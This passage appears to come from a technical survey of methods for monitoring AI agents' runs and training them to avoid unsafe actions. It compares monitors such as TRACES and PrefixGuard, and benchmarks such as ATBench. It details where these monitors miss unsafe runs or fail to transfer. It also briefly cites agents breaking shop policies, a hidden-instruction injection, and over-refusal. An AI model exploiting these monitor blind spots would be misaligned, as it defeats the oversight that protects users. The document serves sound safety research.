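*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the predicates from the log. Developers still choose which variables to record, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. A program then builds a decision tree from yes-or-no questions about these variables, such as "has the agent written any files?". Each leaf is a symbolic state.

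To choose a question, the program measures how well it predicts the agent's next action. Entropy, written *H*, is the uncertainty about the next action in bits. If a question divides a set *B* of recorded situations into *B*₀ and *B*₁, its information gain is

*H*(*B*) − (|*B*₀|/|*B*|) · *H*(*B*₀) − (|*B*₁|/|*B*|) · *H*(*B*₁).

The program picks the question with the highest gain, then repeats this in each branch until no question gains enough.

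This criterion needs no labels, but it may ignore differences that matter for safety. If the agent always reads the record again after asking for approval, whether or not the tool returned an error, a question about errors doesn't help to predict the next action, so its gain is zero and the two situations stay together. If the program predicted harm instead, the same question would reduce the uncertainty from 0.242 to 0.036 bits, a gain of 0.206. The prototype uses the next action, but an appendix to *TriCEGAR* also lets the program classify each situation by whether the run later breaks the safety property. Recorded unsafe runs would then help to decide where the states divide.

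The program builds a Markov decision process from the leaves. This is like a Markov chain, but it gives probabilities only for the outcomes of each action, not for the choice of action. The program uses unsmoothed frequencies as the probabilities, so the model contains only transitions that appear in the log.

### Splitting a state after a counterexample

The second part of the proposal adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from software verification. The method starts with a coarse model of a system and checks whether a property holds. If it doesn't, the model checker produces a counterexample, which may be a real fault or a result of the coarse model. In the second case, the method splits a state to remove the false counterexample and checks again. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends CEGAR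 to probabilistic systems and treats a counterexample as valid if the original system can exhibit the same behaviour.

An AI agent has no such exact description, so Koohestani and colleagues check counterexamples against the log. They store all the recorded runs in a prefix tree and call a counterexample spurious if no run in the tree supports it. For example, the path *rd* appears when the safe runs *rad* and *ard* share one state for all reads. No recorded run took that path, so the program would split the state, ideally according to whether the agent had approval.

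The same loop would not fix the 4% example. The log contains 40 runs in which the agent deleted a record without approval, so the counterexample is genuine and the program would not split the state. Checking against the log can reveal paths that the abstraction created by joining parts of different runs, but it can't reveal when an average hides a high risk in a few runs.

The method can't prove that an unrecorded path is impossible, and Koohestani and colleagues say that it gives no guarantee about behaviour outside the log. They have not yet implemented the refinement loop. The prototype builds the first decision tree and the decision process, checks simple properties and scores runs.

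### The test of TriCEGAR

The test used a simple agent that reads and writes files. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal traces from random file operations and another 1,000 with injected anomalies, such as extreme lengths, very unequal numbers of reads and writes, or malformed file paths. These negative traces were unusual but not necessarily unsafe.

The program multiplies the probabilities of a run's transitions and flags the run if the product is unusually low compared with those of earlier runs. Longer runs tend to have lower products because more probabilities are multiplied, so the live monitoring method compares runs only at fixed checkpoints, for example after 10, 20 and 30 steps.

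The prototype detected anomalies in length and in the balance of reads and writes, but it raised many false alarms for the latter. Koohestani and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They suspect that some symbolic states are too general and expect the refinement loop to help.

The score is also weak for safety because an unusual choice of action doesn't lower it by itself. Each factor is the probability of an outcome given the agent's action. Suppose a log contains one deletion without approval, and it succeeded. The model then assigns success a probability of 100% for that action in that state, so the next such deletion would look normal if it succeeded, however rarely the agent deletes without approval.

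One of the proposed warnings is similarly lenient. The program would raise it when the minimum probability of failure, over all the ways the agent could choose its tools, exceeds a threshold. If the agent could still ask for approval, that minimum is zero, so the program would raise no warning even if the agent deletes without approval in most runs. To warn about the agent's actual behaviour, the program would need the probability of each choice, which ProbGuard's Markov chain includes.

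### Updating the model while the agent runs

TriCEGAR builds on *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a framework that sits between the agent and its tools and records each transition as it happens. A background process updates the frequencies in a Markov decision process and periodically reruns the model checker. Developers define the states and actions by hand in a configuration file, a task TriCEGAR aims to automate.

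Updating the model keeps the estimates current when the agent or its tools change, for example when the approval tool becomes unreliable, but it doesn't split a state that is too coarse. Koohestani demonstrates the framework on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The framework can estimate the chance of a successful fix or the number of steps still needed. The demonstration doesn't test whether the estimates prevent unsafe actions. Repeated checking can also become slow for complex agents.

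### Letting a language model choose the abstraction

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the symbols. The model reads all the runs, proposes categories for actions and observations, merges categories with similar meanings, and then labels every step of every run. Alergia, the state-merging algorithm that compares the frequencies of next actions, learns a Markov chain from the labelled runs.

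ProbGuard always treats two moments with the same predicate values as the same state. Alergia can assign them to different states if the runs continue differently, so its states can reflect earlier events that the current symbol leaves out. Alergia could therefore separate runs with a tool error from runs without one, provided that the language model gives errors their own category. If the model merges "approval failed" with "approval requested", the difference is lost before Alergia starts.

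Keeping states separate also takes data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned each chain from 20 runs of an agent that tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. In the 4% example, one run in 20 had a tool error. When one run is compared with 19, no difference can be significant at the 5% level in the standard version of Alergia's test, so Alergia would merge the two situations even if the single run ended in harm and none of the others did.

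The chains captured useful information about how to succeed. In tests on 12 vulnerable computers, a small language model broke in on 1 of 60 attempts without help, and on 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one step at a time. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to give this kind of advice and to explain the agent's behaviour, and left monitoring a running agent to future work.

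## Neural monitors trained on safe and unsafe runs

ProbGuard can distinguish two situations only if someone has written a predicate for the difference. A neural network can take the whole record of a run as input, including messages and tool results, and learn from labelled runs which details distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. But those details may have nothing to do with safety. If the agent is more polite in the safe training runs, the network can separate the two groups by tone without learning anything about approval.

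### How ATBench's runs were made

Real agents produce few unsafe runs, so researchers often train and test monitors on generated ones. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. For each run, a planner was given a type of risk and a set of candidate tools, and wrote a blueprint containing the user's task, the steps, the point where the risk appears and the intended outcome, safe or unsafe. A chain of simulators then wrote the user's request, the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies, so no agent carried out the tasks. The runs average about nine turns and together use 1,954 different tools.

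Each kind of risk combines one of eight sources, one of 14 failure modes and one of ten harms. In one example, a hidden instruction leads the agent to post a summary to a chat server without verifying it. The generator also made pairs of runs from the same scenario. In the unsafe run the agent fails, and in the safe run the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. Both runs in a pair share a topic, so the topic can't be used to tell which one is unsafe.

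After automatic filters had removed implausible runs, five reviewers audited the whole dataset and corrected only five of the safe/unsafe labels. The labels therefore largely reflect what the planner intended. Each run has a single label, with no mark on the step that went wrong. *AgentDoG* (2026), which used an earlier, 500-run edition of the dataset, counts a run as unsafe if unsafe behaviour is observable at any step, so most steps of an unsafe run may be harmless.

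### From one label per run to a score per step

A monitor that has to stop an agent in time needs a score after every action. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such a monitor using only labels on whole runs. A separate language model, the observer, reads the record of the agent's run, and TRACES takes the observer's internal activations at each action. The monitor doesn't use the agent's own internals.

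TRACES first learns eight recurring patterns in these activations, without using labels, and measures how closely each step matches each pattern. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that processes the steps in order and keeps a running summary, then computes the risk score from the activations, the pattern scores and the change in both since the previous step. The risk score is meant to be the probability that the whole run will turn out unsafe.

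The simplest way to train such a score is to give every beginning of a run the label of the whole run. Suppose half the recorded runs are *rrrrd*, in which the agent reads the record four times and deletes it without approval, and half are *rrrra*, in which it obtains approval instead. The beginning *r* is labelled "unsafe" in half the runs and "safe" in the other half, so its best score is 50%. That is the correct probability in this log, but a monitor with any alarm threshold below 50% would stop every run at the first read. A score of 50% is also far too high for an agent that rarely deletes without approval.

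TRACES changes the labels' weights. In a safe run, every beginning has a target of 0. In an unsafe run, every beginning has a target of 1, but step *t* of *T* counts in proportion to

((*t*/*T* − ρ)/(1 − ρ))^γ,

and not at all if *t*/*T* is below ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, chosen here for illustration, the five steps of *rrrrd* have weights of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The table shows the scores that would fit these weighted targets best.

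| Beginning | Share of runs that turn out unsafe | Best score, run label on every beginning | Best score, TRACES weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| *rr* | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| *rrr* | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| *rrrr* | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| *rrrrd* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weights prevent alarms at the start, but the score is no longer a probability. It rises from 0% to 63% over four identical reads, although nothing in the run has become more dangerous. The full training objective has two more terms, one that makes the final score match the run's label and one that rewards scores that rise during unsafe runs.

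The schedule assumes that evidence of danger accumulates towards the end of a run. In *drrrr*, the agent deletes the record first and then reads four times. The longer prefixes rightly have a target of 1, because they all contain the deletion. But the deletion step has a weight of 0, so training does little to teach the monitor to raise an alarm when the deletion happens.

Labelling the steps avoids this guesswork, but a person or model has to supply the labels. *JANUS* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to label 75,180 beginnings of runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, so the monitor can learn that model's mistakes. *HINTBench* (2026) marks the risky steps themselves and leaves out errors that do not affect safety.

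### What the TRACES weights achieve

Li and colleagues trained TRACES on 60% of ATBench, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. They compared it with two simpler ways of using the run labels. One gives the run's label to every opening portion of the run. The other scores each step separately and applies the label only to the most suspicious steps, so harmless steps in an unsafe run don't have to be scored as unsafe. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs.

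| Use of the run's label | Unsafe runs flagged before the last step (of 99) | Safe runs flagged before the last step (of 101) |
|---|---|---|
| On every beginning | 86 | 66 |
| TRACES weights | 41 | 13 |
| Only on the most suspicious steps | 23 | 1 |

Labelling every beginning causes many false alarms, as expected. TRACES avoids most of them but fails to flag more than half of the unsafe runs before the last step. The third method catches even fewer, but its alarms are almost always correct, so it might suit an engineer who wants to stop runs automatically.

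Li and colleagues also tested on ASSEBench, a benchmark with 1,476 records about safety and 817 about security. The early ranking in the table is the average AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a run.

| Monitor | ATBench accuracy | ATBench early ranking | ASSEBench safety accuracy | ASSEBench security accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACES, Llama-3.1-8B as observer | 85.5% | 0.779 | 85.4% | 97.6% |
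| TRACES, Qwen3-4B as observer | 83.0% | 0.822 | 81.6% | 95.0% |
| AgentDoG, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5% | 0.629 | 83.4% | 88.9% |
| ShieldAgent | 78.0% | 0.560 | 77.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 51.5% | 0.550 | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.5% | 0.504 | 50.3% | 47.6% |

AgentDoG is the fairest comparison for TRACES because Li and colleagues fine-tuned it with labels from the same benchmarks. On ATBench, TRACES classified only six more of the 200 test runs correctly than AgentDoG did. TRACES was much better at ranking runs early, but it had learned from partial runs as well as complete ones, while AgentDoG had learned only from complete runs.

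The prompted models score lower in Li and colleagues' tests than in *ATBench*, which reports an accuracy of 69.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues report 51.5% and 53.5%. Qwen3-4B catches 6.4% of unsafe runs in one paper and 100% in the other. With a test set of 200 runs, scores could differ somewhat from the full benchmark by chance, but not by this much. Li and colleagues' prompt can restrict the record to one type of event, so the models may not have seen the whole run. If the higher figures are right, TRACES beats the best prompted model by about nine points, after learning from 600 labelled ATBench runs.

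At the end of the run, the Llama version of TRACES catches 91 of the 99 unsafe test runs and wrongly flags 21 of the 101 safe ones. If 20 in 1,000 runs were unsafe, precision would be about 8% at the same rates.

Some of the errors involve the kind of check the approval rule requires. In one safe run, the agent confirmed that a payee was active and verified before sending a payment reminder, but TRACES's score jumped right after this check. In an unsafe run, the user told the agent to ignore credit limits, and the score stayed low throughout as the agent ran up costs through a series of ordinary-looking calls.

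### PrefixGuard and its warnings of failure

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on runs by real agents and then extracts a finite automaton that people can inspect. The labels come from each benchmark's final check and record whether the agent succeeded at its task, not whether it did harm.

The monitor turns each step into a list of weighted word frequencies. A small network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event types, and a GRU computes a risk score from the sequence of types. Huang and colleagues train both networks together, so the event types are learned from the labels. The types have no names, and different tool calls can be assigned to the same type.

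PrefixGuard also has to turn a label on a whole run into labels on its beginnings. The user chooses a horizon *H*, and a beginning counts as positive if the run fails within *H* more steps. With *H* = 3, only the last four beginnings of a failed run are positive. This rule is reasonable for failure, which the benchmark judges at the end, but it would be a poor way to label harm. In *rdrrrr*, the beginning *rd* would count as negative because four more steps follow, although the agent has just deleted a record without approval.

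The experiments cover four collections of 6,047 to 34,397 runs each. Huang and colleagues measure ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives. The results below are for *H* = 3. The best baseline is a recurrent network whose only inputs are each tool's name and status.

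| Collection | Share of positives | Best baseline, AUPRC | PrefixGuard network, AUPRC | Extracted automaton, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.483 | 0.836 | 0.776 |
| tau2-bench | 0.087 | 0.618 | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.468 | 0.591 | 0.506 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.398 |

The network did better than every baseline in all 24 combinations of collection and horizon. Most of the gain comes from reading the full content of each step. A network that averages the word frequencies of all steps so far, ignoring their order, did at least as well as PrefixGuard in 15 of the 24. Averaging may be enough to predict failure, but *ad* and *da* have the same average, so a monitor that relies on it could miss a deletion that came before approval.

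### What is lost in the automaton

To extract the automaton, PrefixGuard replaces each step with its most likely event type and builds a prefix tree. It then merges states with similar failure rates, provided that their successors are similar too. If *n* and *m* beginnings end in two states, the states' failure rates may differ by at most

√(½ ln(2/η)) · (1/√*n* + 1/√*m*),

with η = 0.05. For two states with 100 beginnings each, the limit is 27 percentage points, so failure rates of 10% and 35% can be merged into one. RPNI undoes a merge if a single rejected run contradicts it. This test compares rates, so it tolerates beginnings that appear with both labels.

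The automata have 5 to 32 states on average and keep an average of 90.9% of the network's AUPRC, but this share varies widely. On TerminalBench at *H* = 3, the automaton keeps only 72% and ranks beginnings less accurately than the best baseline.

The loss can be much greater once the user sets an alarm threshold. Huang and colleagues chose thresholds intended to flag at most 10% of successful runs. On WebArena, the network then caught 51% to 66% of failed runs, depending on the horizon, while the automaton raised no alarms at any horizon. The threshold came from 136 successful runs, at most 12 of which were allowed to exceed it. At least 15 of them passed through the automaton's riskiest state, so the threshold could not be set low enough for that state, or any other, to raise an alarm.

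The same happened on SkillsBench at horizons of 24 steps or more. A stricter merging rule removed nearly all the silent cases, but it produced automata with 80 to 167 states instead of about a dozen, and these are harder for a person to inspect. On tau2-bench and TerminalBench, the small automata caught over 96% of failed runs at *H* = 3 within the limit on false alarms.

An engineer can also recover some lost distinctions by combining the automaton with a written rule. One state in a tau2-bench automaton had a failure risk of 13.8%. Huang and colleagues added the rule that an agent must read something between any two changes it makes. This split the state into three, with failure risks of 9.8% for runs that were ready for another change, 15.8% for runs that still needed a read, and 30.8% for runs that had broken the rule.

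They used the same technique to check 359 customer-service runs against five shop policies, such as refunding only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. The agent broke a policy in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones, so more than half of the runs with a violation were labelled "success". In five of those 21 runs, the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action.

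### Testing on an unfamiliar benchmark

In the PrefixGuard experiments, every task in the test set also occurs in the training set. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents. The random split of ATBench likewise puts runs from the same generator, with the same tools and kinds of risk, in both the training and test sets.

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) ran a harder test. Their monitor, TACIT, also reads a language model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on parts of six benchmarks and tested it on other parts, then repeated the experiment, each time leaving one benchmark out of training. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. Random guessing on a balanced benchmark gives about 50.

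| Benchmark tested | Part of it used in training | Left out of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 6.3 |
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 9.6 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 11.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 11.7 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 33.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 | 18.1 |

On ATBench, the monitor's performance falls from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing. More elaborate versions of TACIT drop by a similar amount. The best one falls from an average of 86.2 to 65.7, still slightly above the 61.1 of AgentDoG, the strongest existing monitor in the comparison.

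A new benchmark changes the tools, the kinds of risk, the writing style and the standard for calling a run unsafe all at once, so the 33.7-point drop can't tell us how much the monitor had relied on style. Still, the drop shows that a high score on familiar runs is weak evidence of how well the monitor will perform on a company's own agent.

Li and colleagues also trained TRACES on ATBench and tested it on ASSEBench without retraining. They describe its recall as strong and its F1 as competitive, but say its early ranking was worse than after training on ASSEBench. High recall is weak evidence of transfer, because a monitor that flags too many runs also has high recall.

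### Nearly identical pairs

A pair of runs that differ in one relevant detail gives a more precise test, since style and topic stay the same. Jiao and Anderson used pairs from TraceSafe with identical messages and an identical final action. The runs differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls, which leaves out some information in the unsafe version. They measured how often a monitor gives the unsafe run the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

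Three existing safety models, which answer "safe" or "unsafe" in words, did no better than chance at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, yet their activations differed between the two. Jiao and Anderson averaged the activations for unsafe runs and for safe runs, then used the difference between the averages to score pairs that they had not used to compute it. This method ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly using activations from the safety models and up to 98% using activations from general language models.

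To check whether the score was only detecting shortened tool descriptions, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls, which shouldn't affect safety. The score fell to near chance, so it depends on whether the edit concerns the tool in use.

But the score learned from these tool pairs was less accurate at ranking pairs that differed in openly harmful content, and a score learned from harmful content did worse on the tool pairs. A monitor trained on only one of these kinds of danger may therefore miss the other.

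### The harmful pattern or the style of the generator

TRACES gives some evidence of what a monitor learns from ATBench. Li and colleagues examined the steps that most strongly matched each of its eight patterns. For one pattern, 96.7% of these steps came from unsafe runs. Typically, a tool returned an irrelevant web page, such as an encyclopedia article, and the agent continued anyway. For the pattern that covers logins and access to sensitive accounts, the figure was only 56.7%, barely above the share of unsafe runs in the benchmark.

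Failing to check a tool's output is one of ATBench's failure modes, so the first pattern may reflect a real danger. Or it may be a side effect of the simulators, if they produced irrelevant pages mainly when writing unsafe runs. Cho and colleagues' classifier did well on ATBench with features such as message lengths and error rates, which also suggests that superficial details carry information about the label. One could test the monitor on safe runs in which a tool returns an irrelevant page and the agent notices and stops. The monitor should flag these runs if it has learned to react to the irrelevant page itself rather than to the agent's failure to check it.

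ATBench's labels would also make it possible to leave one failure mode out of training while keeping the generator the same. A large drop in performance would then point to the unfamiliar danger as the cause, because the style would not have changed. The opposite test needs familiar dangers in runs from another source. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts ATBench to two other agent systems but uses the same generation process, so a monitor that relies on the generator's style could still do well on those runs.

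An engineer could make such a test for the record-deleting agent by editing real logs. Removing the approval from *rad* gives the unsafe run *rd*, so the score should rise. Removing the approval from *ra* gives *r*, which is just as safe, so the score should stay the same. If the score rises in both cases, the monitor has learned that approval is a sign of a safe run, but not that deletion requires it.

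## Training the agent itself on good and bad runs

Engineers can also use labelled runs to train the agent itself. The learned model is then the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the agent acts on any errors in the model. If the record-deleting agent's policy over-generalises from *rad* to *rd*, the agent deletes a record without approval.

Good runs are easy to use because training can raise the probability of each recorded action. For a bad run, developers can lower the probability of its actions, train the agent to prefer a good run, or train on the bad run with a label marking it as bad and then ask for good behaviour when the agent is used.

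### Lowering the probability of a whole run

Let π(*x* | *s*) be the probability that the policy gives to action *x* in situation *s*. The probability of a run's actions is the product of these terms, so its logarithm is their sum. To make a bad run of *T* steps less likely, training can minimise

*L* = log π(*x*₁ | *s*₁) + … + log π(*x*_T | *s*_T).

Every action in the run appears in this sum, so training pushes against all of them, including the harmless ones.

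Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of reading, a 40% chance of obtaining approval and a 10% chance of deleting, both at the start and after one read. A neural network usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1 against the unsafe run *rd*, assuming the network can adjust its scores independently in the two situations.

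| Situation | Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | read | 50% | 30.0% |
| Start | obtain approval | 40% | 59.1% |
| Start | delete | 10% | 10.9% |
| After one read | delete | 10% | 2.8% |

The step makes deletion after a read much rarer, as intended. But it also penalises the harmless read, and some of the probability that reading loses goes to immediate deletion, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to perform *d*, a different unsafe run. RPNI similarly learned to accept *d* when *rd* was its only negative trace.

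This loss also has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a few bad runs can dominate training. Using −log(1 − π) for each action avoids this, since that term approaches zero as the action becomes rare, but it still penalises every step.

### Preferring a good run, or labelling the bad one

If training raises the probability of *rad* and lowers that of *rd* with equal weight, the two terms for the first read cancel. Only the steps after the runs diverge affect the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this comparison. For a good run τ⁺ and a bad run τ⁻, the loss is

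*L* = −log σ(β [log(π(τ⁺)/π₀(τ⁺)) − log(π(τ⁻)/π₀(τ⁻))]),

where π₀ is the policy before this training, β scales the difference and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the good run paired with *rd* is *ad* instead of *rad*, the two runs differ from the first action, so training treats the initial read as part of what was wrong with *rd*. The loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two runs, so it can improve even when the good run becomes less likely. Suppose the probability of *rad* falls from 40% to 20% while that of *rd* falls from 10% to 1%. With β = 1, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.18, although the agent now performs the good run half as often. The total probability of all other runs has risen from 50% to 79%, and some of them may be unsafe.

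Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to language-model agents in *Trial and Error*. They first trained an agent to imitate expert runs, then had it attempt the tasks itself. They paired its failed attempts with successful expert runs on the same tasks and trained the agent on these pairs. They could then repeat the cycle with new failures.

In *Learning From Failure* (2024), Renxi Wang and colleagues added text to each task requesting a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on how the recorded run had ended. The model learned to imitate both kinds of run, but in use it was prompted only for correct solutions. This avoids penalising harmless steps. If the training data included unsafe runs, however, the model would also learn to produce harmful behaviour on request, and safety would depend on who controls the added text.

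Both studies used runs that had failed their tasks, not runs labelled unsafe.

### Learning from missed goals

A robot exploring alone has no expert runs to imitate. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) lets it learn from its own runs by changing each run's goal afterwards to the one it reached. If the robot sets out for point B and ends up at point C, the run becomes a demonstration of how to reach C. But this discards the information that the same actions were a poor way to reach B. It can also turn a mistake into a good example, as when an agent deletes record 4471 instead of 4417 and the run is then used to teach it how to delete 4471.

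Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, add negative feedback about the original goal. Their method, GCSL-NF, trains a network to estimate *p*(*g* | *s*, *x*), the chance of ending near goal *g* after taking action *x* in state *s*. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training uses the binary cross-entropy

*H*(*p*, *y*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*),

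which pulls an estimate *p* towards a target *y*. Each run contributes in two ways:

- For a state *g*′ that the run did reach, the loss is *H*(*p*(*g*′ | *s*, *x*), 1) + α Σ *H*(*p*(*g*′ | *s*, *y*), 0), where the sum covers all possible actions *y*. The first term raises the estimate for the recorded action. The second, with α = 0.2, lowers all the estimates slightly.
- For the original goal *g*, the loss at step *t* is γ^(*T*−*t*) *H*(*p*(*g* | *s*_t, *x*_t), *q*(*s*_T, *g*)). The target *q* measures how close the final state came to the goal, and γ gives earlier steps less weight.

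A second network learns *q* from the agent's own runs. It treats states within five steps of each other in the same run as close, and states further apart or from different runs as distant. Nobody has to define a distance or a reward. But Zhang and colleagues note that the network can confuse unrelated places that look alike, so a run could get credit for a goal it never reached.

The table shows the final distance to the goal in four of their simulated tasks, where lower is better. The last column gives the best result from four other methods.

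| Task | GCSL-NF | GCSL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Area with an obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.213 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.334 |

Negative feedback helped most where the direct route was blocked or the task had several stages. The combined loss did better than either part alone in the area with an obstacle. The agent got stuck when it trained only on relabelled successes, and it learned slowly when it trained only on feedback about original goals.

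Another experiment shows how learning from successes can entrench a habit. Before the main training, Zhang and colleagues taught the agents to move right whatever their goal. GCSL never recovered, because each rightward run became a successful demonstration for a goal on the right. GCSL-NF almost returned to its normal performance, because those runs counted against moving right when the goal was elsewhere.

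### When avoiding failure encourages harm

The loss for the original goal gives every step of a run the same target. If the record-deleting agent reads a record and obtains approval, but the database is down when it tries to delete, all three steps get a target near 0. With an illustrative discount of γ = 0.9, their weights are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the discount barely reduces the approval step's penalty for the database failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish failures caused by a bad action from those caused by a faulty machine or an impossible goal.

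This can make an agent less safe. Suppose a supervisor refuses one request in ten, so the record is deleted in 90% of runs where the agent asks for approval and in every run where it deletes without asking. Judged only by the original goal, the best estimates of success are 0.9 for asking and 1 for deleting without asking. The agent picks the action with the higher estimate, so it would never ask. More failed runs would confirm this preference, because the agent asked for approval in all of them.

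Training therefore needs a separate signal for harm. Zhang and colleagues add one by "clamping", which sets the target of an unsafe action to 0 regardless of where the run ended. They do this in both parts of the loss so that an unsafe action doesn't become a good example for another goal. In the approval example, clamping would lower the estimate for unapproved deletion to 0, and the agent would ask for approval. Unlike a penalty on the whole run, clamping doesn't change the targets of harmless steps. But it requires a program that recognises each unsafe action, so its negative labels come from a written prohibition.

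### The danger-zone experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent still obeys a safety rule after the safeguards that enforced it are gone. The agent is a point that moves in small steps across a square with sides of length 2. At the centre is a circular danger zone of radius 0.4, with an inner core of radius 0.2. Starts and goals lie outside the zone, but the shortest route between them may cross it.

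During training, a program detects actions that would take the agent into the zone. It can block them, clamp their targets, or do both:

| Setting | What the agent does instead of the unsafe action | Target of the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Re-select | takes the safe action with the highest estimate | unchanged |
| Stay | remains where it is | unchanged |
| Clamp | nothing, the unsafe action goes ahead | 0 |
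| Re-select and clamp | takes the safe action with the highest estimate | 0 |
| Stay and clamp | remains where it is | 0 |

All these measures are off during evaluation, so the agent can enter the zone, and a low rate of entry can't be due to blocking. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 test trips per method and setting, using agents trained from five random starting points. They plot the results without giving figures for each setting, and report that almost all the GCSL-NF variants reached their goals accurately while avoiding the core. The plotted routes go round the zone, which supports their conclusion that the policy itself learned to avoid it.

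The experiment provides less evidence about negative feedback itself. Two of the five settings use blocking without clamping, so if almost all five worked, clamping may not have been necessary. Blocking alone can teach a detour, because the agent's recorded runs then contain only safe routes. Ordinary GCSL also entered the core less often after training with "re-select", although it reached its goals less accurately than GCSL-NF.

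All five settings protect the agent during training, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. By a rough calculation, an agent that knew nothing of the danger and travelled in straight lines between random starts and goals would avoid the core on more than four trips in five. The main measure also counts a trip through the outer part of the zone as a success. The zone stayed in the same place throughout, so the agent may have learned to avoid a location without learning to recognise danger.

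### A rule about the route

The danger-zone rule depends only on where the agent is about to go, whereas the approval rule depends on what it did earlier. In another square, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that also depends on earlier actions. The agent had to pass through the top-left corner when travelling from the bottom-left to the top-right, and through the bottom-right corner on the way back.

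Training discarded parts of runs that crossed the square without visiting the required corner, so these violations could not serve as good examples. It also set the target of every step in a violating run to 0, including steps that a correct run might contain. GCSL-NF learned to follow the required routes more reliably than two reinforcement-learning methods that received a penalty after each violation.

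Although the rule concerns history, the agent can obey it without remembering anything. Its goal indicates the direction of travel, and its position shows how far it has come. A policy such as "go up along the left edge, then right along the top" is enough. The record-deleting agent does need memory if the screen looks the same before and after approval, because otherwise it would treat approved and unapproved deletions alike.

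### Agents that are safe because they do too little

An agent that never deletes anything can't break the approval rule, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only violations, even though it is useless for its job. This is over-refusal, which means refusing or avoiding acceptable tasks, and it is a form of under-generalisation in the agent's own behaviour. Training against *rd* can cause it if the network learns that deletions are bad whether or not they are approved.

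The danger-zone experiment includes a simple version of this error. Some of the reinforcement-learning agents avoided the core only by staying far away from it, and didn't reach their goals. Zhang and colleagues could detect this because they measured the distance to the goal as well as entries into the core.

A similar test for a language-model agent needs harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden ones. For the approval rule, these would include approved deletions, some of them through tools that didn't appear in training, and requests to read a record that someone else will delete. An agent that has learned the rule should complete all of these and refuse an unapproved deletion through a new tool. Testing on the training tasks can't distinguish this agent from one that has memorised which action to avoid.

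### Turning warnings into written rules

A policy's weights don't show which rule it has learned. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, keeps the language model's weights fixed and has it write its rules down. The method, EPO-Safe, repeats four steps:

1. The model plans several attempts at a task, following its current written rules. At first these say only to reach the target efficiently.
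2. A simulator carries out the plans. After a dangerous action, it reports that the action was dangerous but gives no reason.
3. The model compares attempts with and without warnings, and proposes what might have caused the danger.
4. It writes up to ten rules, which replace the old ones in its prompt.

The method seems circular, because a program that can recognise danger must already contain some version of the rule. Gallego replies that recognising a dangerous action is easier than explaining it, since a reviewer may see that a push did damage without knowing which direction would have been safe. This is plausible for human reviewers, but in the experiments the warnings came from exact conditions in the simulator, such as "the agent stepped on the button".

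The main tests used five small grid worlds and two language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), with three repetitions of each combination. Each repetition had three rounds of three attempts. Judging by the published medians and ranges, 27 of the 30 final rounds contained no warnings. The median alone can be misleading because, with three repetitions, it can be zero even if one fails completely. In a world where the agent has to move a box, one repetition with Claude still ended with three warnings.

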